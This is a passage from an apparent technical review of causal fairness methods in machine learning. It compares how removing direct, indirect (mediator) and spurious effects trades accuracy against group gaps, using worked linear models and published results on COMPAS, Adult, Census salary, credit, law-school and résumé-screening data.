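The residual method increased squared error about twice as much as leaving out race and sex did. Most of each model's error comes from variation in grades that none of the models could predict, so the errors look close together. The table does not include the error of a constant prediction, so it does not show what share of the predictive power the fair models lost.

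Kusner and colleagues also simulated counterfactual records for students, using the causal model that treats knowledge as a hidden variable. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions of the predictor that used all inputs, but changing a student's sex hardly did, because sex had little influence on earlier grades or exam scores in the fitted causal model. This check relied on the same causal model that produced one of the fair predictors, so it could not test whether that model was correct.

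Subtracting a group average is enough only if the groups' distributions have the same shape. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) matches ranks instead. For example, a man at the 70th percentile of earnings-related experience among comparable men receives the value at the 70th percentile among comparable women. The method estimates percentiles with random forests, which average many decision trees, and lets the analyst leave permitted mediators unadjusted.

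Plečko and Meinshausen's method changes the data, so any model can be trained on the result. It assumes that each man would have kept his rank as a woman, which nobody can verify. They showed that some guarantees for whole groups hold even if this assumption is false. When every mediator needs adjusting, these guarantees hold because the men's adjusted values have the women's distribution, no matter which man receives which value.

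All of these methods require a causal diagram. In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network that doesn't need one. They generated about 1.5 million artificial causal mechanisms and drew a dataset from each. Every dataset had two versions of the outcome, one with the protected attribute's influence and one computed after cutting all arrows out of the attribute. The network was trained to predict the unbiased outcome from the biased data, which took about three days on one graphics card. A user with a new dataset only has to state which column is the protected attribute.

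Different causal models can still fit the same data. The network in effect averages over the explanations that its artificial training data made plausible, so its predictions are fair only to the extent that the real mechanism resembles those explanations. It also handles only yes-or-no attributes without confounders, and it removes the attribute's whole influence, so an employer cannot choose to permit the part that passes through qualifications.

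### Constraining some mediators and permitting others

Employers often want to keep the effect of sex or race that runs through qualifications but remove the effect that runs through proxies, such as a name or address. Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness formalise this by requiring that the decision stay the same when the attribute takes its counterfactual value along the forbidden pathways and keeps its actual value along the others. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that ordinary counterfactual fairness is the special case in which every pathway is forbidden.

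Splitting can preserve a lot of accuracy. Suppose a qualification index and a neighbourhood index each transmit an indirect effect of 0.25. The groups differ by 0.25 on qualifications, where each unit adds 1 to the prediction, and by 1 on neighbourhood, where each unit adds 0.25. Each index has a variance of 1 within groups. Dropping qualifications raises the mean squared error by 1.02, while dropping neighbourhood raises it by only 0.08 and removes just as much of the gap. Many proxies probably resemble the neighbourhood index, which separates the groups well but predicts little of the variation within them.

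Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, combined splitting with adjustment. On the Adult census data, they forbade the direct effect of sex on income and every pathway that begins with marital status, including those that continue through education or work. They allowed sex to influence education and work in other ways. Their method has three steps:

1. Infer hidden variables that stand for whatever makes people differ in marital status, education and work, apart from the causes in the diagram.
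2. Recompute marital status from these variables as if everyone were a man.
3. Recompute education and work from the adjusted marital status, while the person's actual sex still acts on them directly, and predict income with the direct effect switched off.

The corrected predictions were about 80% accurate, compared with 83% for the same model without the correction. An earlier method by Nabi and Shpitser averaged over marital status, education and work, which discards the information these variables contain about the individual. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, below the 74% that Chiappa and Gillam describe as the level of a dummy classifier.

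The 80% figure depends on when training stops. If the hidden variables depend on sex, they can bring the forbidden effect back into the predictions, so Chiappa and Gillam penalised this dependence. Before the penalty took effect, accuracy was 81.7%, but the hidden variable for marital status still depended strongly on sex. With the penalty, accuracy was 80.2% after 8,000 training steps, 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000. Chiappa and Gillam tracked the hidden variables' dependence on sex but not the forbidden effect remaining in the predictions, so their model and the earlier method's model may not be equally fair, which limits the accuracy comparison.

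On German credit records, accuracy was 76% both with and without adjustments to savings, housing and current account status. But the test set had only 300 people, so the margin of error is about 5 percentage points.

### When one mediator feeds another

Chiappa and Gillam's split depends on sorting the arrows that leave the protected attribute into forbidden and permitted ones. They forbid the arrow from sex to marital status and everything downstream of it, but permit the arrow from sex to education. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes a similar case, in which the attribute is allowed to affect a mediator through a second, permitted mediator but not directly.

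When a permitted and a forbidden pathway share their first arrow, their effects cannot be separated using data. Nabi and Benkeser call the shared mediator a recanting witness.

A small example shows the problem. Half of women and half of men hold a degree. All graduates work in professional jobs, nobody else does, and only graduates in those jobs earn a premium of 1. The analyst wants to measure the effect of sex on pay through education, excluding the part that continues through occupation. The analyst first treats everyone as a woman, which gives an average premium of 0.5, and then gives each person the education they would have had as a man while keeping the job they would have had as a woman.

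If sex makes no difference to anyone's education, the effect is zero. But the records would be the same if being a man reversed everyone's education, so that only people who would lack a degree as women would have one as men. Then nobody would have both the degree and the professional job, and the average premium would fall to zero. The effect could be anywhere between −0.5 and 0, and more data would not narrow the range.

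The problem disappears in a linear model without interactions, because only the average education of each group matters. In other models, the analyst can split the paths by their first arrow or accept a range instead of a single value. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a method by Wu and colleagues that computes the bounds of such a range.

### Permitted and proxy mediators in résumé screening

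*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) applies the split to language models that score job applicants. It uses 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, generated from US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states vary with sex, race and age roughly as they do in reality. It classes education and experience as permitted and name and state as proxies.

Yu and colleagues then divided the indirect effect into one part for qualifications and one for proxies. Since the two can influence each other, the size of each part may depend on which the analyst switches first from women's values to men's. They averaged each part over the two orders, which is the Shapley rule with two members, so the parts always add up to the whole indirect effect.

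Four language models scored text résumés and four vision-language models scored images of résumés, with and without a photo. Combining occupations, formats, models and two protected attributes (sex and race) gave 120 cases. They found:

- Both the permitted and the proxy parts differed from zero in 53 cases.
- Only the permitted part did in 6 cases, and only the proxy part in another 6.
- In 6 cases, direct and indirect effects of opposite sign left almost no total effect, so an audit of average scores would have found nothing.
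- Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

With 120 cases and tests at the 5% level, about six apparent effects of a given kind could arise by chance, so the patterns with six cases are weak evidence. The 53 cases are harder to dismiss as chance. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which date from 2024, so the counts are little evidence about current systems.

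Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 cases without a photo. They took this to mean that the models inferred sex or race from details such as names and used it. But by their own definition, an effect that runs through a name belongs to the proxy pathway. A more likely explanation is that they grouped variables with many values into broad categories before estimating the effects, so any effect that ran through the lost detail was counted as direct. An auditor who measures proxies coarsely will also tend to mistake proxy effects for direct ones.

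The study measured effects, but its artificial applicants had no job performance to predict, so it cannot show how much accuracy a screener would lose without names and addresses.

### Continuous attributes

For a continuous attribute such as age, *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* constrains the derivatives along each pathway. These constraints apply to every person, so effects on different people cannot cancel out.

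These requirements can conflict even when the forbidden pathway is a single arrow. A predictor can drop the direct effect of age and keep the exact effect of prior offences only if the two do not interact:

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial w\,\partial x}\,E[Y \mid x, w, z] = 0.$$

If each prior offence raises the risk of reoffending more for a young defendant than for an old one, a model that ignores age cannot give prior offences the right slope at every age.

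The paper's simulations compare a linear outcome with one equal to $X \cdot Z \cdot W$ plus noise. In the linear case, penalising violations of both requirements brought the predictor close to satisfying them. Penalising only the direct effect was more accurate but distorted the permitted slopes, which fell from about 1 to 0.5. In the multiplicative case, reducing one violation increased the other. Replacing $X$ by its average, a simple form of full-model averaging, predicted poorly in this case because the average is zero, so even a perfectly fitted model would predict zero for everyone.

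To block a pathway through a mediator, the analyst can set the mediator's slope to zero, which amounts to dropping it, or generate a substitute. The paper's substitute is a prediction of the mediator from background variables alone. Unlike rank matching, this discards whatever makes people with the same background differ. In the linear model, suppose that background variables unrelated to sex explain a share $\rho$ of the variance of occupation within groups. The cost of removing the indirect effect is then

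$$g^2\left(\frac{b^2}{4} + (1-\rho)s^2\right).$$

This accuracy loss is 0.76 when $\rho = 0.3$. With no background variables it is 1.0625, the same as when occupation is dropped. It would fall to 0.0625, the loss under mediator adjustment, only if background variables explained occupation completely.

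## Removing spurious effects

Courts in Broward County, Florida, use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) reports that the median age at assessment there was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Younger adults are more likely to reoffend. Race does not cause age, but a predictor that uses age will tend to give Black defendants higher scores.

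This happens even with a simple rule. Rudin and colleagues predicted an arrest within two years for every defendant aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The rule ignores race and criminal record, but among people who were not arrested again, it wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10% more often than white defendants.

### One rule, two sets of people

A direct or indirect effect compares two versions of the same person. A spurious effect instead applies one rule to two different sets of people, as Plečko and Bareinboim explain. For a predictor $f$ and group $x$, it is

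$$\mathrm{NSE}_x(f) = \sum_z E[f \mid x, z]\,\big(P(z \mid x) - P(z)\big).$$

For Black defendants, the first factor is the average prediction at age $z$, and the second is how much more common that age is among Black defendants than among all defendants. The effect is zero if the groups have the same age distribution or if the average prediction does not vary with age. Whoever builds the predictor can change only the first factor.

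The linear model needs one more variable to show the cost. Let $X$ be 1 for Black and 0 for white defendants, with equal numbers of each, and let $Z$ be an index of youth. Its average is $d$ higher among Black defendants, and its variance within each group is $t^2$. The outcome is a continuous measure of reoffending:

$$Y = aX + gW + hZ + \text{noise of variance } 1.$$

Suppose $d = 0.5$, $h = 1$ and $t = 1$. (A six-year age difference would be half a standard deviation if the standard deviation of age within each group were 12 years.) The spurious effect is $hd/2 = 0.25$ for Black defendants and −0.25 for white defendants, so age adds $hd = 0.5$ to the group gap.

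This is the same kind of product as the indirect effect, with $d$ in place of the attribute's influence on the mediator. The accuracy costs are also similar:

| Method | Excess loss | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping $Z$ | 1.0625 | Everything age reveals about individuals |
| Forcing both spurious effects to zero (cheapest predictor) | 0.94 | Most of what age reveals about individuals |
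| Shifting $Z$ by group averages | 0.0625 | The average age difference between the groups |

Dropping $Z$ while keeping the other weights has an accuracy cost of $h^2(t^2 + d^2/4)$. As with a mediator, nearly all of this cost comes from losing information within each group, and refitting the model with race still included leaves the gap unchanged.

### Shifting age by group averages

One method replaces $Z$ with $Z - dX$, which measures each person's age relative to their own group. In Broward County, this would mean treating a 27-year-old Black defendant roughly like a 33-year-old white defendant. As with mediator adjustment, the excess loss is only $h^2d^2/4$.

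The difficulty becomes clear when the terms in $X$ are collected:

$$f = (a - hd)X + gW + hZ + c.$$

The adjustment lowers a Black defendant's score by 0.5 relative to that of a white defendant with the same age and record. An auditor who uses recorded ages will find that the spurious effect remains and that the direct effect has fallen by 0.5 to offset it. Shifting a mediator causes the same disagreement between tests, but it at least compensates people for a difference that the attribute caused, whereas race did not cause the age difference here.

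### Age also acts through the criminal record

So far, age has affected the outcome only directly. In the standard fairness model, confounders may also influence mediators, and older defendants have had more time to accumulate convictions. Suppose that $W$ is an index of criminal record with $W = bX + kZ + \text{noise}$, where $k = -0.5$ because young people have shorter records. With $g = 1$, the spurious part of the gap is

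$$(h + gk)\,d = (1 - 0.5) \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

Dropping age while keeping the weight on the record leaves $gkd = -0.25$. The spurious effect is as large as before but now favours Black defendants, whose records are shorter on average because they are younger.

Removing the spurious effect requires halving the weight on age instead of setting it to zero. The remaining half corrects the record for the time a person has had to build it up. Halving the weight adds 0.27 to the squared error, about a quarter of the 1.06 added by dropping age. Dropping a confounder can therefore reduce accuracy more than necessary and still fail to remove its effect.

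### Why each group needs its own constraint

The group gap contains the spurious effect for Black defendants minus the spurious effect for white defendants. Plečko and Bareinboim require both effects to be zero, because constraining only the difference would allow two nonzero effects to cancel.

Suppose that Black defendants make up 20% of the sample and that age acts only directly. An analyst who constrains only the difference between the two spurious effects could leave the weight on youth at 1 for white defendants and set it to −0.25 for Black defendants. Both spurious effects would then be −0.1, so their difference would be zero. The excess loss would be 0.35, compared with 1.04 for dropping age, because most people's predictions would hardly change. But among Black defendants, the youngest would get the lowest predicted risk, the reverse of the real pattern.

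With equal groups and two constraints, the smallest possible excess loss is

$$\frac{I^2}{4} + \frac{I^2}{V}, \qquad I = hd, \qquad V = e^{d^2/t^2} - 1.$$

For $I = 0.5$ this is 0.94, compared with 0.50 for an indirect effect of the same size. The formula is the same as the one for the mediator except that the second term is twice as large, because both groups' rules have to change instead of one.

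Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* also gives a version with a single spurious constraint, which compares the members of both groups under one group's rule. That version lowers the loss in accuracy to 0.50, but the other group's predictions keep their full dependence on age. The measured loss from removing a spurious effect therefore depends partly on which definition the analyst chooses.

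### Dividing the effect among several confounders

Defendants of different races may differ in sex as well as age, and a court may want to treat the two differently. Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations*, showed how to give each confounder its own share of the spurious effect. The idea is that learning a person's race is also evidence about their age and sex. The method blocks this evidence for one confounder at a time:

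1. Start with the group's actual average outcome.
2. Give the first confounder the distribution it has in the whole population. Let the remaining confounders keep the distribution they have in the group among people with each value of the first. The change in the average is the first confounder's share.
3. Do the same for the next confounder, and continue until every confounder has its population distribution.

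With $i$ confounders reset, the average is

$$\sum_z E[Y \mid x, z]\; P(z_{i+1}, \dots, z_k \mid z_1, \dots, z_i, x)\; P(z_1, \dots, z_i).$$

The shares add up to the whole effect because the intermediate averages cancel, as they do when the excess loss is split among pathways.

In one of their examples, there are two yes-or-no confounders. The first makes the second more likely, each makes membership of the group more likely, and each adds 1 to the outcome. The group's average outcome is 2.24, but it would be 2 if everyone in the population belonged to the group, so the spurious effect is 0.24. Resetting the first confounder lowers the average to 2.10. The first confounder's share is therefore 0.14 and the second's is 0.10. (The published shares are 0.06 and 0.18, because the calculation uses the same conditional probability for both values of the first confounder.)

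The two confounders in this example are interchangeable in the data. Each occurs in half of the population, and both have the same association with the group and the outcome. The first gets the larger share only because it causes the second, so resetting it also changes the second. If the second caused the first instead, the same data would give the second the larger share.

An analyst therefore has to know the causal order of the confounders. Averaging over all possible orders would not remove this requirement, because some orders place an effect before its cause, and data cannot determine the shares for those orders. Plecko and Bareinboim prove this with two models that generate identical data. When only the second confounder's own background factors are held at their population distribution, the average outcome is 1 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Once the effects are defined, the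 analyst can still average over the orders in which they are *removed*, which are separate from the causal order.

The analyst can compute the contribution of a set of hidden common causes if none of them affects the outcome directly and the set includes every hidden source of confounding that influences the same recorded confounders. This condition is sufficient, but the paper gives no general formula for the contribution.

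Berarducci and colleagues include the split by confounder in their software. They proved that the order of the mediators makes no difference in a linear model if the mediators are independent of each other given the attribute and the confounders. They could not prove a similar result for confounders because each step conditions on a larger set of them.

In the COMPAS data, the spurious effect for white defendants was −2.6 percentage points. Age accounted for −2.2 points (margin of error 0.4) and sex for −0.4 (margin of error 0.2).

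The split matters when a predictor may use only some of the confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical lawsuit in which a judge lets a risk predictor use age but not sex. The predictor must then keep the part of the spurious effect that comes from age and remove the part from sex. Plečko and Bareinboim allow for this by giving each confounder its own constraint. On the COMPAS estimates, about 85% of the spurious effect for white defendants would remain.

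### Should the effect be removed at all?

Counterfactual fairness places no limit on spurious effects. A defendant's age would be the same if their race were different, so a rule that flags everyone aged 24 or under is counterfactually fair, even if it flags many more Black defendants than other defendants.

The case for this position is that the rule treats any two people of the same age alike and does not use race. Shifting ages by group averages would end that equal treatment, while dropping age would reduce accuracy. Rudin and colleagues doubt that any useful predictors of reoffending would remain if courts used neither age nor criminal history. The decision would then return to judges, whose reasoning may also be biased and is harder to inspect.

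Demographic parity requires equal average predictions across groups. Once the direct and indirect effects are removed, the spurious effect is the whole remaining gap, so parity requires removing it too. If the other effects remain, they may offset the spurious effect, so that parity holds without removing it. Plečko and Bareinboim applied three standard parity methods to the COMPAS data. All three substantially reduced the gap, but they did not bring the direct, indirect and spurious effects to zero.

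Supporters of parity can point out that a detained defendant bears the same burden whether the group difference came from race or from age. As Rudin and colleagues acknowledge, any policy aimed at young people disproportionately affects Black defendants in this population. Some possible confounders are also much harder to defend than age. Plečko and Bareinboim list zip code as one, and lenders have long used location in ways that shut out minority neighbourhoods. If a lender's causal diagram has no arrow from race to zip code, counterfactual fairness lets the lender use zip code freely.

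The age difference among defendants may partly result from how police treat race. Race cannot change a person's age, but it may affect who is arrested. If police arrest young Black people more readily than young white people, this contributes to the age difference, and the scores of a predictor that uses age will partly reflect that treatment. We cannot tell from the median ages of 27 and 33 how much of the difference arose this way.

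In causal fairness analysis, the user decides which effects to remove. Plečko and Bareinboim describe legal standards that range from forbidding only the direct effect to forbidding every effect except where business necessity justifies an exemption. In their procedure for adjusting data, the user specifies which variables are exempt. If the confounders are not exempt, the procedure first matches their distributions across the groups, then does the same for the mediators and finally for the outcome.

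People do not always make this choice consistently. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias in 2016. Its regression compared defendants of the same age, which implies that age is a legitimate reason for different scores. But ProPublica also compared false positive rates without accounting for age, and the rule based on age alone is unfair by that test. Rudin and colleagues suggest comparing error rates within each age group, which would explicitly permit the spurious effect of age.

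## Costs measured pathway by pathway on real data

In the linear model, removing a direct effect lowers accuracy only a little, while removing the effect of an informative mediator lowers it a lot. Plečko and Bareinboim looked for this pattern in three real datasets, on salaries, reoffending and credit default.

They do not report how many people each dataset contains. Their error bars are standard deviations over only ten bootstrap resamples, so they are rough. If the estimates are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the reported one. The networks may also be too small to extract all the predictive information in the mediators. If so, removing the mediators' effect would reduce accuracy more with a stronger model.

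### Salaries in the 2018 Census data

In the first analysis, a hypothetical government sets salaries for new employees with a model trained on Census records. Plečko and Bareinboim report how the error and the gap between men and women change for every order in which the effects can be removed. Removing the direct effect narrowed the gap in predicted log salary by 0.20 and raised the root mean squared error by at most 0.01. Removing the indirect effect narrowed the gap by 0.15 but raised the error by 0.06 to 0.07. Removing the spurious effect raised the error by 0.02 to 0.03. It also widened the gap by 0.06, because women in these data have slightly more favourable backgrounds than men.

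The sign of the spurious effect in dollars is uncertain, but the widening also supports the interpretation that this effect favours women and that the three dollar figures add up to \$13,431.

Together the three effects add up to a gap of 0.29, so men's typical predicted salary is about 34% higher than women's. Removing the direct effect alone reduces this to about 9%. The fairness-utility ratio is at least 20 for the direct effect and a little over 2 for the indirect effect. The data give no useful upper limit for the direct effect's ratio because the excess loss from removing that effect is so close to zero.

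The algebra of the linear model explains most of this. Averaging out a direct effect $a$ adds at most $a^2/4$ to the squared error, which is 0.01 when $a = 0.2$. Plečko and Bareinboim report only changes in error, but if the unconstrained model had a root mean squared error of 0.7, removing the direct effect would raise it to at most about 0.707, which fits the measured change.

Narrowing the gap by another 0.15 need not add much to the squared error either, since $0.15^2/4$ is 0.0056. But the error rises from 0.70 to 0.77, which adds 0.103 to the squared error. About 95% of the increase from removing the indirect effect must therefore come from lost information about individuals, such as which women earn more than other women. This share is between 92% and 96% for any starting error from 0.5 to 1.

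With a starting error of 0.7, the direct effect would have to be 0.64 for its removal to reduce accuracy as much as removing the indirect effect does. Men would then earn 90% more than women with the same background, education and job. The measured direct effect is 0.20, a difference of about 22%.

### Reoffending and credit default

The COMPAS analysis compares white and non-white defendants in Broward County. The confounders are sex and age, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the current charge. The outcome is reoffending within two years.

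The credit analysis compares men and women, with age as the only confounder. Its mediators are marital status, education, employment and financial history, and its outcome is default on a credit payment. (Plečko and Bareinboim date these records to 2018, although the repository entry they cite is from 2016.)

Accuracy was measured by AUROC on both datasets. On the COMPAS data, removing the indirect effect lowered the AUROC by about 0.12 and narrowed the gap in predicted risk by 5 percentage points. Removing the spurious effect lowered the AUROC by 0.06 and narrowed the gap by 3 points. The direct effect played no significant role in the predictions, and removing it barely changed the AUROC.

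A loss of 0.12 in AUROC is large because guessing gives 0.5. If the unconstrained model scored 0.70, the loss would remove more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the spurious effect has the best fairness-utility ratio in the COMPAS data. The rounded figures give it a ratio of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the indirect effect. Rounding alone could reverse that order, so the data do not clearly show which of the two is better to remove.

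In the credit data, removing the indirect effect lowered the AUROC by 0.05 and narrowed the gap by only 1.5 points. Removing the direct or spurious effect did not significantly change either the AUROC or the gap. The eight predictors therefore fell into two clusters, four that kept the indirect effect and four that removed it, and Plečko and Bareinboim found no statistically significant differences between predictors in the same cluster.

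This resembles the case in the linear model where the groups barely differ on a mediator that predicts the outcome well. Financial history is probably such a mediator. It separates reliable borrowers from unreliable ones among both men and women, so cancelling its small association with sex wastes a lot of information.

The choice of loss may also affect the measured costs. In a linear model, averaging out a direct effect shifts the predictions for everyone in a group by the same amount. This can change how a man ranks relative to a woman, but not how two women rank relative to each other. If the groups are the same size, half of all pairs are unaffected. Removing an indirect effect can also change the order within groups, so more of its effect shows up in the AUROC.

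### Cheap because there was little to remove

The Census data was the only dataset in which removing the direct effect narrowed the gap a lot while reducing accuracy only a little. In the other two datasets, accuracy fell little because there was almost no direct effect to remove. A court that barred this kind of direct effect from its risk scores would lose almost no accuracy, but the gap between white and non-white defendants would barely change.

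In *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025) write that removing direct effects "often incurs minimal accuracy loss while substantially reducing disparity", and that constraining mediators such as education or occupation reduces accuracy more. The claim about mediators holds in all three of Plečko and Bareinboim's datasets, but the claim about direct effects holds only in the Census data, not in COMPAS or credit default. None of the three datasets is medical.

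The pattern may be quite different in hospitals. The same review, by Mesinovic and colleagues, describes an analysis of deaths in intensive care that compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia and African-American with white patients in the United States. In both countries, minority patients had a higher risk of death through the indirect pathway, because they had worse chronic health, more severe illness and more urgent admissions. The direct effect lowered their risk, with minority patients more likely to survive than otherwise similar majority patients. The researchers attributed this to poorer access to primary care, which leads to intensive care admissions for less severe conditions.

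Removing the direct effect from a mortality model would raise minority patients' predicted risk, because that effect lowers it. If their predicted risk was already higher overall, the gap would widen. The review gives no accuracy figures here, but the example shows that removing an effect may not reduce a disparity, even if accuracy barely falls.

Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal perspective, contrary to some earlier studies. This holds for their datasets in the sense that removing at least one effect in each substantially reduces accuracy. It holds less well for single pathways, since removing the effect caused little or no measurable loss of accuracy in four of the nine combinations of dataset and effect. These were the direct effect in all three datasets and the spurious effect in the credit data.

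### Linear models on three more datasets

Tierny and colleagues provide independent evidence about linear models. They measure unfairness as the distance between the groups' distributions of predictions, and split it into four parts. Let $\hat a$ be the model's weight on the protected attribute. For each group $x$, let $m_x$ and $s_x$ be the average and the standard deviation of the part of the prediction that comes from all other inputs. Then

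$$\text{unfairness} = \underbrace{\hat a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(m_X)}_{\text{indirect}} + \underbrace{2\hat a\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, m_X)}_{\text{interaction}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(s_X)}_{\text{structural}}.$$

The structural part is positive when predictions are more spread out in one group than in another, even if both groups have the same average prediction. In that case, a high cutoff will select more members of the group whose predictions vary more.

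Tierny and colleagues also derive the most accurate predictor that gives every group the same distribution. It takes each person's standing relative to their own group, then applies a common average and a common spread. If $z$ is a person's standardised score within group $x$, the prediction changes by

$$(\bar s - s_x)\,z + (\bar\mu - \mu_x),$$

where $\mu_x$ is the group's average prediction and the bars denote averages over the groups. The mean square of this change is $\mathrm{Var}(s_X) + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_X)$, which is exactly the unfairness of the original model. So for squared error, the formula that divides up the unfairness also divides up the accuracy cost of removing it.

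In the linear model of pay, removing both the direct and indirect effects by mediator adjustment has a total accuracy cost of 0.25. The direct and indirect parts are 0.0625 each, the interaction is 0.125 and the structural part is zero. The interaction is the kind of shared cost that the Shapley rule splits equally between two pathways.

A firm can also remove only part of the unfairness. Moving a fraction $t$ of the distance from the unconstrained predictor to the fully equalised one adds $t^2$ of the excess loss of full equalisation. A predictor that keeps a share $\varepsilon$ of the unfairness therefore has $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2$ of that loss. Halving the unfairness adds only about 9% of the loss that removing it entirely would.

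Tierny and colleagues use "indirect bias" to mean bias from any input that correlates with the protected attribute, whether or not the attribute influences it. This category includes both indirect and spurious effects, so their experiments can separate only the direct effect from everything else.

They used three datasets and repeated each experiment 50 times:

- **Crime:** violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities, with a protected attribute based on the Black share of the population.
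- **Law school:** students' grades, with race as the protected attribute.
- **Intensive care:** a blood pressure reading for more than 130,000 patients, with ethnicity as the protected attribute.

The models were compared by the largest difference between two groups' cumulative distributions of predictions. A value of 0.43 means that, at the cutoff where the groups differ most, the share of predictions below the cutoff is 43 percentage points higher in one group than in the other.

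Averaging out the protected attribute, which removes its direct effect, left the root mean squared error unchanged to the reported precision in all three datasets. It reduced the distance between the groups substantially only for the law students, from 0.43 to 0.08. The distance fell from 0.61 to 0.54 for the communities and from 0.15 to 0.14 for the patients. Dropping race and refitting the law-school model left a distance of 0.13, as one would expect if grades and test scores partly stand in for race.

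Accuracy may have fallen slightly even though the reported errors did not change. Kusner and colleagues, who also predicted law students' grades, found that leaving out race and sex raised the root mean squared error by 2.4%. The same percentage increase in the law-school model here would add 0.009 to its error of 0.37, which rounding could hide.

Full equalisation raised the error little or not at all on two of the three datasets. For the law students the error stayed at 0.37, and for the patients it rose from 10.3 to 10.4, while the distances between the groups fell to 0.07 and 0.03 respectively. On the crime data the error rose from 0.15 to 0.19, an increase of about 60% in squared error.

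The result is probably due to the method, which, like mediator adjustment, uses the protected attribute explicitly and keeps the ranking within each group. It therefore loses only the differences between groups, which were largest in the crime data.

### When most of the gap is direct

The Adult census data can seem to show the opposite pattern to COMPAS. In the simpler of Berarducci and colleagues' two analyses, the direct effect accounted for about 16 of the 19 percentage points of the sex gap in income. That analysis left out occupation, so the direct effect includes occupation's influence.

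The study did not measure accuracy, but the size of the effect limits how much could be lost. Averaging out a direct effect of 0.16 adds at most $0.16^2/4 = 0.0064$ to the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If a quarter of people have a high income, the outcome has a variance of 0.19, so the added error is about 3% of the variance. Removing the effect would close 84% of the gap.

Suppose a bank turns these probabilities into yes-or-no predictions with a cutoff of one half. With equal numbers of men and women, averaging out sex lowers men's probabilities by 8 points and raises women's by 8. The prediction therefore changes only for men within 8 points above the cutoff and women within 8 points below it. If each percentage point near the cutoff contains 1% of people, 8% of people get a different prediction. The men whose predictions change have about a 54% chance of a high income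 on average, so their predictions were right about 54% of the time and are now right about 46% of the time, a loss of 8 points. Accuracy falls by the same amount for the women whose predictions change, so overall accuracy falls by 8% of 8 points, or 0.64 points.

So a large direct share does not by itself mean that removing the direct effect loses much accuracy. But the loss grows with the square of the effect, so removing a direct effect of 16 points loses about 28 times as much accuracy as removing one of 3 points, while closing only about five times as much of the gap.

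The one or two points of accuracy that Di Stefano and colleagues' strongest penalty cost on Adult are of the same order.

Earlier experiments on Adult also treated the pathways through marital status as impermissible. Nabi and Shpitser's 2018 method reduced accuracy by 10 points, and Chiappa and Gillam's reduced it by 3. The 2018 method relies on policymakers, legal experts or the public to say which pathways are impermissible (Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2022).

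### The results side by side

The table collects the measurements on real data, including those given earlier for each type of effect. Arrows point from the less constrained model to the more constrained one. "Distance" is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions, and RMSE is root mean squared error.

| Data and attribute | Source | Effects removed | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
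|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census salaries, sex | Plečko and Bareinboim | direct | RMSE +0 to 0.01 | −0.20 (log pay) |
| | | indirect | RMSE +0.06 to 0.07 | −0.15 |
| | | spurious | RMSE +0.02 to 0.03 | +0.06 |
| COMPAS, race | Plečko and Bareinboim | direct | about 0 | about 0 |
| | | indirect | AUROC −0.12 | −5 points |
| | | spurious | AUROC −0.06 | −3 points |
| Credit default, sex | Plečko and Bareinboim | direct | about 0 | about 0 |
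| | | indirect | AUROC −0.05 | −1.5 points |
| | | spurious | about 0 | about 0 |
| Crime, race | Tierny and colleagues | direct | RMSE 0.15 → 0.15 | distance 0.61 → 0.54 |
| | | all | RMSE 0.15 → 0.19 | distance 0.61 → 0.12 |
| Law school, race | Tierny and colleagues | direct | RMSE 0.37 → 0.37 | distance 0.43 → 0.08 |
| | | all | RMSE 0.37 → 0.37 | distance 0.43 → 0.07 |
| Intensive care, ethnicity | Tierny and colleagues | direct | RMSE 10.3 → 10.3 | distance 0.15 → 0.14 |
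| | | all | RMSE 10.3 → 10.4 | distance 0.15 → 0.03 |
| New York pretrial release, race | Yang and Dobbie | direct | variance explained 4.5% → 4.3% | 5.6 → 2.1 points |
| Experian credit, age | Di Stefano and colleagues | direct (proxy effects) | precision 0.96 → 0.89 | 28 → 9 points |
| Adult, sex | Di Stefano and colleagues | direct (proxy effects) | accuracy 0.85 → 0.83 | 10 → 6 points |
| Adult, sex | Chiappa and Gillam | direct and through marital status | accuracy 83% → 80% | not measured |
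| Adult, sex | Nabi and Shpitser | direct and through marital status | accuracy 82% → 72% | not measured |
| Law school, race and sex | Kusner and colleagues | direct and indirect | RMSE 0.873 → 0.918 | not measured |

The accuracy figures cannot be ranked against one another because they use different measures. Both rows from Di Stefano and colleagues are for boosted trees. Their baseline model already excludes the protected attribute, so the rows measure only the accuracy lost by removing the information about it that the other inputs carried.

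Nine datasets have a result for removing the direct effect alone. The loss of accuracy was close to zero in all of them except Adult and Experian's credit records. But the removal closed at least half of the gap in only four datasets. Three of these, the Census salaries, the law students and the New York defendants, lost almost no accuracy. The fourth, Experian, had the largest loss of precision, although a change in the number of approvals may explain part of it.

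There is less evidence on mediators, because only Plečko and Bareinboim measured how much accuracy is lost by removing the indirect effect alone. They found that removing it reduced accuracy more than removing any other effect in all three of their datasets, but they used only one definition, one training method and ten bootstrap runs. No other row in the table tests that ranking, and the results for law students and intensive care patients suggest that it could change if an analyst adjusted the mediators instead.

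## How the measured cost depends on the causal diagram and the labels

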